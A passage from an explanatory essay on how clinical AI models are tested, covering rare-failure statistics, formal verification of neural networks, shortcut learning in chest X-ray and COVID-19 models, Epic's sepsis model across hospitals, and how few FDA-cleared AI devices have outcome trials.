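However, the limit is an average over all patients. If 1% of them have some rare condition, a sample of 30,000 includes only about 300 of these patients, and finding no failures among them shows only that their failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, testers need 30,000 patients with the condition, which means testing about 3 million patients if they take everyone who arrives. For patients who also have a second, unrelated condition that affects 1% of people, the total is 300 million.

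If testers seek out patients with the condition, 30,000 are enough. But they have to know which group to look for.

Testing also requires the right answer for every patient. If 1% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 300 times in 30,000 cases. At one minute per film, a radiologist would need 500 hours to check 30,000 films and about 25 years of full-time work to check 3 million.

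The rule also assumes that testers draw the sample from the patients the model will be used on. A test that finds no errors at one hospital is weak evidence that the model will work at another, partly because the model may rely on a shortcut that works only at the first.

### Estimating ordinary accuracy

Hospitals usually want to know something much easier, such as whether a model's sensitivity is close to 90%. The number of patients with the disease needed to estimate this to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

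n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 865

Here 0.9 is the expected sensitivity, 0.1 is the expected share of missed cases, 0.02 is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Halving the margin to one percentage point would quadruple the required number, to about 3,460.

If 1% of people have the disease, testers who enroll everyone who comes for screening need about 86,000 people to find 865 cases. Specificity is much easier to measure because nearly everyone in that group is healthy. If specificity were also about 90%, the same study would estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points.

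An archive of past cases reduces the work, since researchers can pick out the patients with the disease. But they have to make sure that the archived cases are as hard to diagnose as those the model will be used on. If the archive holds mostly advanced disease, the measured sensitivity will be too high.

### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers had worked out how hard it is to test for rare failures long before hospitals used deep learning. Butler and Finelli of NASA consider a flight computer that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that only just met this standard would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to wait 1.1 million years for the first failure with one computer, and 114 years with 10,000 computers.

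Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't shorten testing enough to make it practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli use, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

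The standard is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They also calculate what a person should believe after a clean test. If someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

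t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. By the same formula, a model that has handled 30,000 patients without a failure has an even chance of failing at least once in the next 30,000. This agrees with the rule of three, because the same starting assumption gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/n after n patients without a failure.

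Littlewood and Strigini accept that a manufacturer's track record also counts as evidence, but show that it adds little. If all n products built with a company's method have succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for someone who starts with no opinion. After eight successes, the ninth product still has a one-in-ten chance of falling short.

### How far the argument applies to medicine

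Most clinical models don't have to meet a standard as strict as the one for aircraft. A network with 90% sensitivity misses one in ten patients who have the condition, but a hospital may still want it if doctors miss more. Littlewood and Strigini themselves make this exception for robotic surgery, because human surgeons' failure rate is high enough that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

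Clinical models are also quicker to test than flight computers. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.1 million years of testing to meet their standard, while one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years. They set aside systems that receive inputs slowly because flight computers don't, but a network that reads a few hundred X-rays a day does. It could process 30,000 stored films in under an hour. Butler and Finelli warn that checking the answers often takes much longer than running the program, and for X-rays the checking is the slow part.

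So I think the 1993 arguments apply to a clinical model's rare and disastrous errors, such as recommending ten times the correct dose, but not to measuring its ordinary accuracy. They matter more the more widely a model is used. If hospitals used one network on 10 million films a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 1,000 failures a year.

They also apply to updates. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and the only apparent way to be confident in the repair is to run the software for a long time without a failure. This is a bigger problem for neural networks, because retraining can change every weight. A manufacturer that retrains its network to fix one error can't assume that the 30,000 clean cases from the old version count as evidence for the new one.

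Littlewood and Strigini propose designing the system around the software so that nobody depends on the software being near-perfect. They cite guidelines for the UK nuclear industry, under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The industry also relied on separate safety mechanisms.

In a hospital, the separate mechanism is usually a doctor. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independently written programs tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. The same is likely to be true of a network and a radiologist, so if each misses 10% of cancers, together they probably miss more than 1%.

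Suppose 90% of cancers are easy to see and each reader misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are faint and each reader misses 55% of them. Each reader misses 10% of cancers overall, but both miss the same cancer in 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of cases, more than three times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

### Proving a statement about many inputs at once

Ordinary testing covers one input at a time. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to prove that a statement holds for every input in a set, even if the set is infinite. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) writes the goal as

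for every x̃ in X: Φ(x̃) ∉ S

Φ is the network, X is a set of inputs, and S is the set of outputs that count as unsafe. For example, X might contain every version of one X-ray in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε, and S might contain every output that reverses the diagnosis.

The simplest method follows a range of values through the network instead of a single value. In the first example of a network layer, three pixels with brightness values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 and weights of −1, 2 and 0.5 gave a sum of 1.65. If each pixel can move up or down by 0.1, the sum can move by at most 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.35, so it stays between 1.30 and 2.00 for all the infinitely many combinations. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues to the output. If the final range contains no unsafe output, the verifier has proved that no input in the original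 range produces one.

The ranges tend to become too wide. Suppose two units in a network are always equal to each other, with a value between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A verifier that tracks the two ranges separately would allow anything from −1 to 1, so it might fail to prove a true statement.

Better verifiers split the problem into cases. A network replaces negative sums with zero, so the verifier can treat the negative and positive cases of a sum separately and get a tighter range for each. But each split can double the number of cases, so 50 sums of uncertain sign could produce 2^50 cases, or about a million billion.

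Katz and colleagues (2017) proved that deciding whether a network of this kind can produce an unsafe output is *NP-complete*. Running the network on a given input quickly shows whether that input produces an unsafe output. But no known method always finds such an input quickly, or quickly shows that none exists, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method is possible.

The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. Suppose three statements A, B and C can each be true (1) or false (0), and one rule is "A or B or not C". The sum C − A − B is 1 if the rule is broken and zero or negative otherwise. A unit that replaces negative sums with zero therefore outputs 1 if the rule is broken and 0 if it holds. If the network has one such unit for each rule and adds their outputs, the total is zero only if all the rules hold. A fast method for checking whether the total can be zero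 would therefore solve every puzzle of this type, and computer scientists have spent decades looking for one without success.

Like the results on exact explanations, this one concerns the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that included 100 networks built from such puzzles, each with up to 100 true-or-false statements. Four of the tools solved all 100 networks.

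### What verifiers can handle

The contest had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Those problems were a selection, so 94% should not be read as the chance of verifying an arbitrary network.

The largest network had 138 million weights, about 20 times as many as CheXNet, and sorted photographs into everyday categories. The winning tool proved all 18 statements about it. Each statement covered changes to a single photograph, affecting anywhere from one pixel to the whole picture.

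Size is therefore no longer a complete barrier, but the network's design also matters. One set of problems used vision transformers, which classify images using attention, with at most 76,000 weights each. The team that proposed the problems had reduced the number of layers and attention units because such networks are so hard to verify.

Ladner and colleagues also give results for networks trained specifically to resist small changes. For each network, a verifier ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The images come from two collections of small photographs of everyday things, with brightness measured on a scale where 255 is the full range from black to white.

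| Images | Largest change per pixel | Correct on the original image | Proven correct for every allowed change | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Even a change of 2/255, which a person would hardly notice, left a gap of 17.5 points between accuracy and proven accuracy. Training the network to resist larger changes made it much less accurate on the original images. A hospital would have to decide whether the guarantee was worth the extra misdiagnoses.

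Verifiers also give incorrect results. In the contest, the winning tool gave one and the fourth-placed tool gave 94, mostly on a set of text problems. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that software for producing proofs can contain errors. The contest's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that other software can check.

They also warned that a proof applies to a formal description of a product, not to the product itself. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so even with a proof, an output very close to the threshold can end up on the wrong side.

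### A stable answer can be a wrong answer

A proof that small pixel changes can't alter the diagnosis doesn't show that the diagnosis is right. If CheXNet misses a pneumonia, a verifier might prove that it also misses the pneumonia in every slightly altered copy of the X-ray. A program that always outputs "no pneumonia" would pass every stability test without detecting any cases.

To prove that the diagnoses are correct, a verifier would need the specification of pneumonia in pixels that nobody has.

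The allowed changes are also much smaller than the differences between real films. In one set of problems in the contest, a camera moved by around a hundredth of a millimetre, or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. A patient who breathes in or leans to one side moves much further, and a different scanner can change every pixel by more than 2/255.

Allowing larger changes isn't always desirable, either. A small tumour may occupy only a few pixels. If the allowed changes were large enough to erase it, a proof that the diagnosis stays the same would show that the network gives the same diagnosis with or without the tumour.

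Verification is more useful when someone can state exactly what the model should do. The contest's best-known problems involve networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions. These networks have only five inputs, such as the positions of the aircraft, and engineers wrote ten rules for the advice. Three tools settled all 186 problems, with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

Clinical models that use a few measurements could get similar guarantees. A hospital might want to know whether the predicted risk of deterioration ever falls as lactate rises, with the rest of the record unchanged. Some of the contest's networks had to satisfy this kind of rule, so a verifier could determine whether a small enough model follows it for every possible patient. This would exhaustively test one property, but not the accuracy of the predictions.

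### Conversations with no fixed length

Open-ended dialogue makes both verification and sampling harder. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^60 possible strings of 20 words and 10^90 of 30 words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs may, in the worst case, have to try every text up to the permitted length. Conversations have no natural length, although developers set a maximum. A model that accepts 100,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10^500,000 possible inputs of that length alone.

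Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. Proving that a medical chatbot's advice is safe would require much more.

The contest included one medical text problem, on a very small scale. A language model turned each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights sorted the sentences into two classes. One network dealt with medical queries, and another with people asking a chatbot whether it was human. Verifiers checked whether the network always gave the right class within each of 1,080 sets of number ranges, which were built around reworded versions of a sentence. They proved that it did for 418 sets and found a counterexample for each of the other 662.

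A counterexample here is a list of 30 numbers that may not match any actual sentence. The proofs don't cover rewordings whose numbers fall outside the ranges, or the language model that produced the numbers.

The rule of three doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so it still works for conversations if testers can draw them at random and judge them correctly. RAPS reported that the FDA doubts whether representative testing is practical for such devices, but the number of possible inputs doesn't justify that doubt.

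A chatbot is harder to test on past records than a network that reads X-rays, because the chatbot's replies affect what the patient says next. A hospital can test a new network on last year's X-rays, since the images are the same whichever network reads them. But records of patients talking to an older chatbot are not a random sample of the conversations they would have with a new one. People may also ask different questions once they learn what the new one can do.

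Linzmayer and Elhadad found that adding one misleading sentence to a question can change a model's answer. A correct answer to the original question is therefore only weak evidence that the model will answer correctly when the question includes one more sentence.

Long conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If each reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, and failures are independent, a 20-reply conversation has about a 1 in 500 chance of containing at least one dangerous reply. Judging replies is slower than checking a label on an X-ray, because someone has to read them and doctors may disagree about which are dangerous.

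*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* recommends limiting verification to sets of inputs with a precise structure. A symptom checker with 40 tick boxes would qualify and would bring the number of possible inputs back down to 1.1 trillion. But patients couldn't use it to describe a symptom that wasn't on the list.

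## Why can a model pass validation and still be wrong?

A model can pass validation and still be wrong because validation only compares its outputs with the test patients' labels. The model can match those labels by relying on something other than the disease, or do well on average while performing poorly for a particular group. The best-known examples date from 2018 to 2021, but newer models have similar problems.

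### Networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks of CheXNet's design on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. One network trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the two sources combined, but 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone.

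The combined score was higher than either part because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH films. Ranking the films by hospital alone, with Mount Sinai above NIH, gave an AUC of 0.861. The AUC is the share of sick-healthy pairs in which the sick patient ranks higher, with ties counted as half. At these rates, about 73% of the pairs match a sick Mount Sinai patient with a healthy NIH patient, and ranking by hospital orders all of them correctly. Another 25% are ties, which brings the total to about 0.86.

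A network trained to identify which hospital a film came from was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. It detected the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, but could also identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH film were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

To find out whether pneumonia networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each source varied. They tested each network on films from the same two sources and on films from Indiana.

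| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, because only the split of cases changed. The Indiana films included only 39 with pneumonia, so the differences within the last column could be due to chance. The gaps between the last two columns are less likely to be due to chance.

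The network trained on pooled data scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the networks trained on one source, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. But it would have been a mistake to expect the pooled network to match its internal validation score of 0.931 in Indiana.

Building a model for one hospital doesn't remove the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly distinguished emergency department films from ward films in all 6,254 tests. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 32.8% and 41.1%. Zech and colleagues noticed visible differences between the films only when they looked through them by hand.

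### COVID-19 and the letter on the film

Early COVID-19 models had an even easier shortcut. Developers often took all their positive films from one collection and all their negative films from another, so anything that identified the collection also gave the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a model in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their 408 positive films came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones from NIH.

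The networks did well on held-back films but lost half their performance on films from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether this was because published films show unusually obvious disease. They counted the Spanish films as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler models had the same gap.

Heatmaps highlighted the lungs on some films, but also the image's edges and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues swapped these letters between a positive and a negative film. The negative film's z, the number the sigmoid function converts to a probability, rose by 13.85, enough to take a probability from 0.1% to 99.9%. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, only four of 1,000 swaps raised z more.

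They also trained networks on the Spanish films, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative films came from one region. Those networks did well on Spanish films withheld from training but poorly on the first collection. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* also warns that adding data doesn't necessarily eliminate shortcut learning.

External validation exposed these shortcuts because the link between the letters and COVID-19 did not hold at other hospitals. But some of the remaining performance may also have come from shortcuts. In both collections, patients were positioned differently in COVID-positive and COVID-negative films, so a network could have used positioning to tell them apart in either.

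### Sepsis alerts in different hospitals

Distribution shift can worsen a model's predictions even when its inputs are medically sensible. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model from Epic, an electronic records supplier, that alerts staff to patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version was a form of logistic regression, so its calculations were simple, though Epic kept the details private. Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

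*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. According to a summary from NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases and sent alerts for 18% of stays. By those figures, about one alert in eight was correct.

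Differences between patients may not explain the whole drop in performance. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who accepted Epic's analysis but objected to the company's use of billing codes to define sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order can be accurate but too late to help.

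In a later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) separated these causes better by applying one clinical definition of sepsis at four US health systems. The AUC of the model's first version still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Because the formula and the definition were the same everywhere, the variation must have come from differences in the patients, their care or the way staff recorded it.

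Epic released a second version in 2022. It adds up the results of many small decision trees, and each of the four health systems adjusted it using data from its own past patients before use. It beat the first version at every site, but its performance still varied.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the analysis |
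|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The last column covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the model's scores for these patients. If they are included, a threshold of 14 at Michigan would catch about 42% of all sepsis cases.

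The labels can also be wrong. The study's definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis went unrecognised and untreated counted as not having it. A model that also missed the patient would be scored as correct.

Other Epic tools also tend to perform worse in independent studies than in the company's own, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Performance can drop even within the same hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report that a COVID-19 X-ray model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, many of them from a later period.

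### Patients hidden in an average

A model can also perform well overall but poorly on some of the patients it was tested on. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without one.

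The overall AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for patients with and without a drain, if both groups are compared with the same healthy patients. On that assumption, about 60% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. The network was best at finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, but an emergency department would mostly need it to find the others.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a hip fracture network that caught 98% of fractures overall but only 90% of subtle ones. They describe several ways to find groups on which a model does worse. Doctors can list important subgroups before testing, but the list only covers groups that somebody thought of. They can also look through the errors for a common feature, which depends on a person noticing the pattern. Software can sort patients into clusters, though the clusters may not correspond to anything medical.

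Epic's second sepsis model may have a subgroup like this. In 2026, Wong and colleagues found no sign that it worked unusually badly for any age, sex or ethnic group. But it did better at sites where more sepsis began in the emergency department, and they suspect it is worse at predicting sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay. They didn't measure its performance on early and late sepsis separately, so their results can't confirm this.

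### Equally good models that behave differently

Sometimes the training data don't determine which of several models a developer gets. Suppose a network calculates its z from a shadow in the lung, s, and the tilt of the shoulders, t:

z = a × s + b × t

If shadow (s) and tilt (t) are equal in every training patient, only the sum of their weights, a and b, affects the model's predictions for those patients. The training data therefore can't distinguish weights of 1 and 0 from weights of 0 and 1. But the two pairs of weights would give different predictions for a patient at another hospital with a shadow of 2 and a tilt of 0.

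| Weight on shadow | Weight on tilt | z for the new patient | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

All three versions would have had the same test score at the first hospital. This problem is called *underspecification*. In a real network, chance factors such as the starting weights or the order of the images can determine which version training produces.

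For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kinds of model repeatedly with different random settings. Their networks for diabetic eye disease scored almost identically on ordinary test photographs, but differed more on photographs from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The scores of networks that classify skin conditions also varied more on some skin types than on the test set as a whole. Part of that extra variation may be chance, because scores are less precise for small groups.

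D'Amour and colleagues also trained networks to predict acute kidney injury from patient records. The timing and choice of blood tests can predict illness, but they partly reflect a hospital's routines. When the researchers altered that information in the records, the predictions of networks with similar test scores changed in different ways and conflicted for individual patients.

A developer who retrains a model could therefore get the same validation score but different mistakes. Poudel and Veksler's three lung CT networks might be another example, unless noise in LIME caused the differences between the networks' maps.

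Training several versions of a model and testing them under new conditions can reveal underspecification, but only if the testers choose conditions under which the versions perform differently. Testing with a new camera wouldn't expose a network that relies on shoulder tilt if patients everywhere stand the same way.

### When the shortcut works everywhere

*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a hypothetical extreme case in which sick patients are always positioned one way for their X-rays and healthy patients another way, in every population available for testing. One model detects the disease, and another detects the positioning. Both give the same output for every patient, so their validation records are identical, and no statistic calculated from those records can show which model detects the disease.

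Testing at more hospitals can reveal that a model relies on positioning only if positioning doesn't match disease at one of them. The shortcut then fails and testers can see the errors, as happened with the letters on the COVID-19 films. If positioning matches disease in every available population, a model that uses the shortcut gets the same results as one that detects the disease, so testers can't tell them apart by adding hospitals.

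A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one could distinguish the two models, because the first would detect the disease and the second would miss it. By assumption, no such patient ever appears, so testers have to create the case. Oh and Jin suggest editing an image to add the disease without changing the positioning, or finding a ward that positions all patients identically.

The conclusion follows if positioning and disease agree in every patient, but not if they merely predict the label equally well. Two features could each be right 90% of the time but wrong about different patients, so models using them would have the same accuracy but different outputs.

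Real shortcuts are rarely perfect, but they can come close enough to cause the same problem. Suppose 1,000 patients in a test have pneumonia, and five of them are positioned like healthy patients. A model that relies entirely on positioning would miss those five and catch the other 995. Its sensitivity would be 99.5%, which would not raise concern. A tester who suspected positioning could check those five films and see that the model had missed them all. More data can therefore help in practice, as long as testers know which patients to look for.

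A shortcut becomes dangerous when practice changes, or when the patients available for testing differ from those the model will be used on. The second model would never make a mistake if every hospital always positioned sick patients differently from other patients. Chest drains are a more realistic example. Zech and colleagues warned that a network could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung and still generalise well. It might pass tests on archives from many hospitals, where many patients have already been treated, and then miss untreated patients in an emergency department.

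Oh and Jin imagine a model that matches the disease on every possible input. They argue that even this model's internal workings may be nothing like the biology, so a faithful explanation of the model might not be a true account of the disease. This matters to a scientist who wants to learn how the disease works, but not to a hospital that only wants the right diagnosis. Oh and Jin accept that reliable predictions can justify trusting a model's outputs.

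They also consider building known causes into the model's design, which could stop it from using positioning in place of disease. But the designers would already need to know those causes from medicine, not from the validation record.

### Changing one thing at a time

Edited images supply the missing patients. Here are invented outputs for the two models in Oh and Jin's argument.

| Film | Model that detects disease | Model that detects positioning |
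|---|---|---|
| Sick, usual position for sick patients | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Healthy, usual position for healthy patients | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sick, edited to the healthy position | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Healthy, edited to the sick position | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Ordinary validation includes only the first two rows. DeGrave and colleagues ran a test like the one in the last row by moving the shoulders in a COVID-19-negative film to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in positive films. This raised z by 6.57, more than all but four of 1,000 random patches did when moved to the same places.

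The random patches are an important control because any clumsy edit might disturb a network. Even with them, an edit can change more than the tester intended. Moving the shoulders also covers whatever was in the corners. Software that paints in a tumour may leave traces that no real tumour has, and a network could respond to those traces.

Testers also need to suspect a feature before they can edit it. An X-ray has too many features to try them all, so explanation methods are most useful for choosing which ones to test. The heatmaps drew attention to the letters and shoulders, and the swaps showed that both affected the output. A heatmap used this way doesn't have to be reliable, because if it highlights something irrelevant, the tester wastes only one experiment. But a heatmap that highlights nothing suspicious can't rule out a shortcut that nobody suspects.

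DeGrave and colleagues started with an advantage because they already knew that the positive and negative films came from different places. They also trained networks to make negative films look positive and positive films look negative. The networks changed the lungs, but often also added or removed letters. These changes gave the researchers a second source of suspicions and could suggest features that a heatmap had missed.

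Oh and Jin see much the same role for explanations. A faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but someone needs outside knowledge to decide whether the feature it identifies is part of the disease. A heatmap highlights a letter on the image in the same way as a patch of pneumonia, so a radiologist has to recognize that the letter isn't a sign of disease.

Researchers can also check the data for a suspected shortcut before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to detect particular shortcuts. The networks could separate positive from negative films in a public COVID-19 collection by sharpness and contrast, but detected no such shortcuts in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

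Text is easier to edit than an X-ray, so medical language models are well suited to these tests. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the original answer should have chosen the new option. Accuracy fell by 9 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model, though the models tested are now out of date. The drop shows that the original exam scores were a poor guide to how the models would handle a small change. It doesn't prove that they had been matching familiar patterns, because the new option may make a question harder.

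In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from medical questions and found that leading models still often answered correctly. For those questions, a correct answer is not evidence that a model can read the image. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) applied the same principle with misleading sentences, keeping the patient the same and changing only the added claim.

### No model is simply validated

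Van Calster and colleagues (2023) argue in *There Is No Such Thing as a Validated Prediction Model* that a model's performance will vary because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure things differently, and both change over time. One good external validation shows how the model performed in that place and period. They want researchers to test models in many settings, report how much the results vary, and keep validating a model for as long as it is in use.

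Epic's second sepsis model had an AUC of 0.90 at Emory in August and September 2024, among patients with a usable score. That result is reasonable to report, but calling the model "validated" would hide both the AUC of 0.82 at Michigan and the patients without a score.

Testing a model in more places reveals problems that vary from place to place, but not a shortcut that works in all of them. A model with excellent results at 50 hospitals could still depend on the position of a patient's shoulders.

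## How much clinical testing do these models get, and can monitoring fill the gap?

Some researchers want models tested in many settings, but most models get far less testing than that. Hardly any AI device on the US market has a public trial that measured whether patients do better with it. Monitoring after release can catch faults that earlier testing missed, but it is slow, and it can make a model that prevents harm look like one that fails.

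### Three devices out of 1,357

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence on every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device and manufacturer names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". Software then collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's published summaries of cleared devices, and reviewers read each trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov. Finally, the team searched PubMed for papers that cited those numbers.

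| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted on the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial with a patient-centred main outcome | 3 | 0.2% |

A patient-centred outcome is one that matters directly to patients, such as death, a stroke or quality of life. Of the other 31 trials, 28 mainly measured accuracy or another stand-in for health, and three measured processes such as workflow. Only nine of the 34 enrolled more than 500 people. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe all 34 as prospective but list four as retrospective in their breakdown.

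The search probably missed some trials. A manufacturer writes its summary when it applies for clearance, so a trial that starts later won't be in it. Abulibdeh and colleagues also couldn't open every summary, and they didn't look systematically for unregistered studies. A paper that describes a device without naming the product would be hard to find. MedTech Dive reported an earlier count that used a broader definition and found 148 devices with prospective validation, 22 of them in randomised trials.

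So 0.2% is best read as a minimum. But even if the search missed nine out of ten devices with patient-centred trials, there would be only about 30 such devices, or 2%.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) points out that missing public evidence doesn't mean the other devices are unsafe or ineffective. Some of them don't need a trial that counts deaths. If a program measures the volume of a heart chamber as well as a technician but faster, comparing its measurements with the technician's may be enough.

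### Why clearance doesn't require better outcomes

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 668 of the 691 AI devices cleared up to 2023 (96.7%) used this route. New drugs, by contrast, need clinical trials before approval.

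Suppose one program finds collapsed lungs on stored films with 90% sensitivity. A second manufacturer can compare its program with the first, and a third can compare its own with the second. If nobody tested whether the first program helped patients, the later comparisons won't show whether it did. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 22.8% of applications for such devices reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier device.

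The tests that manufacturers do report are often small. Among the 323 summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. A test of that size with no failures still could not rule out a failure rate of up to 1%.

Equivalence is a reasonable standard for a thermometer, because doctors already know what to do with a temperature. The value of an AI alert depends more on how doctors respond to it, which a comparison on stored films can't measure.

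### A trial of 106,000 women

Some breast screening software has had much stronger testing. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports in full on the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

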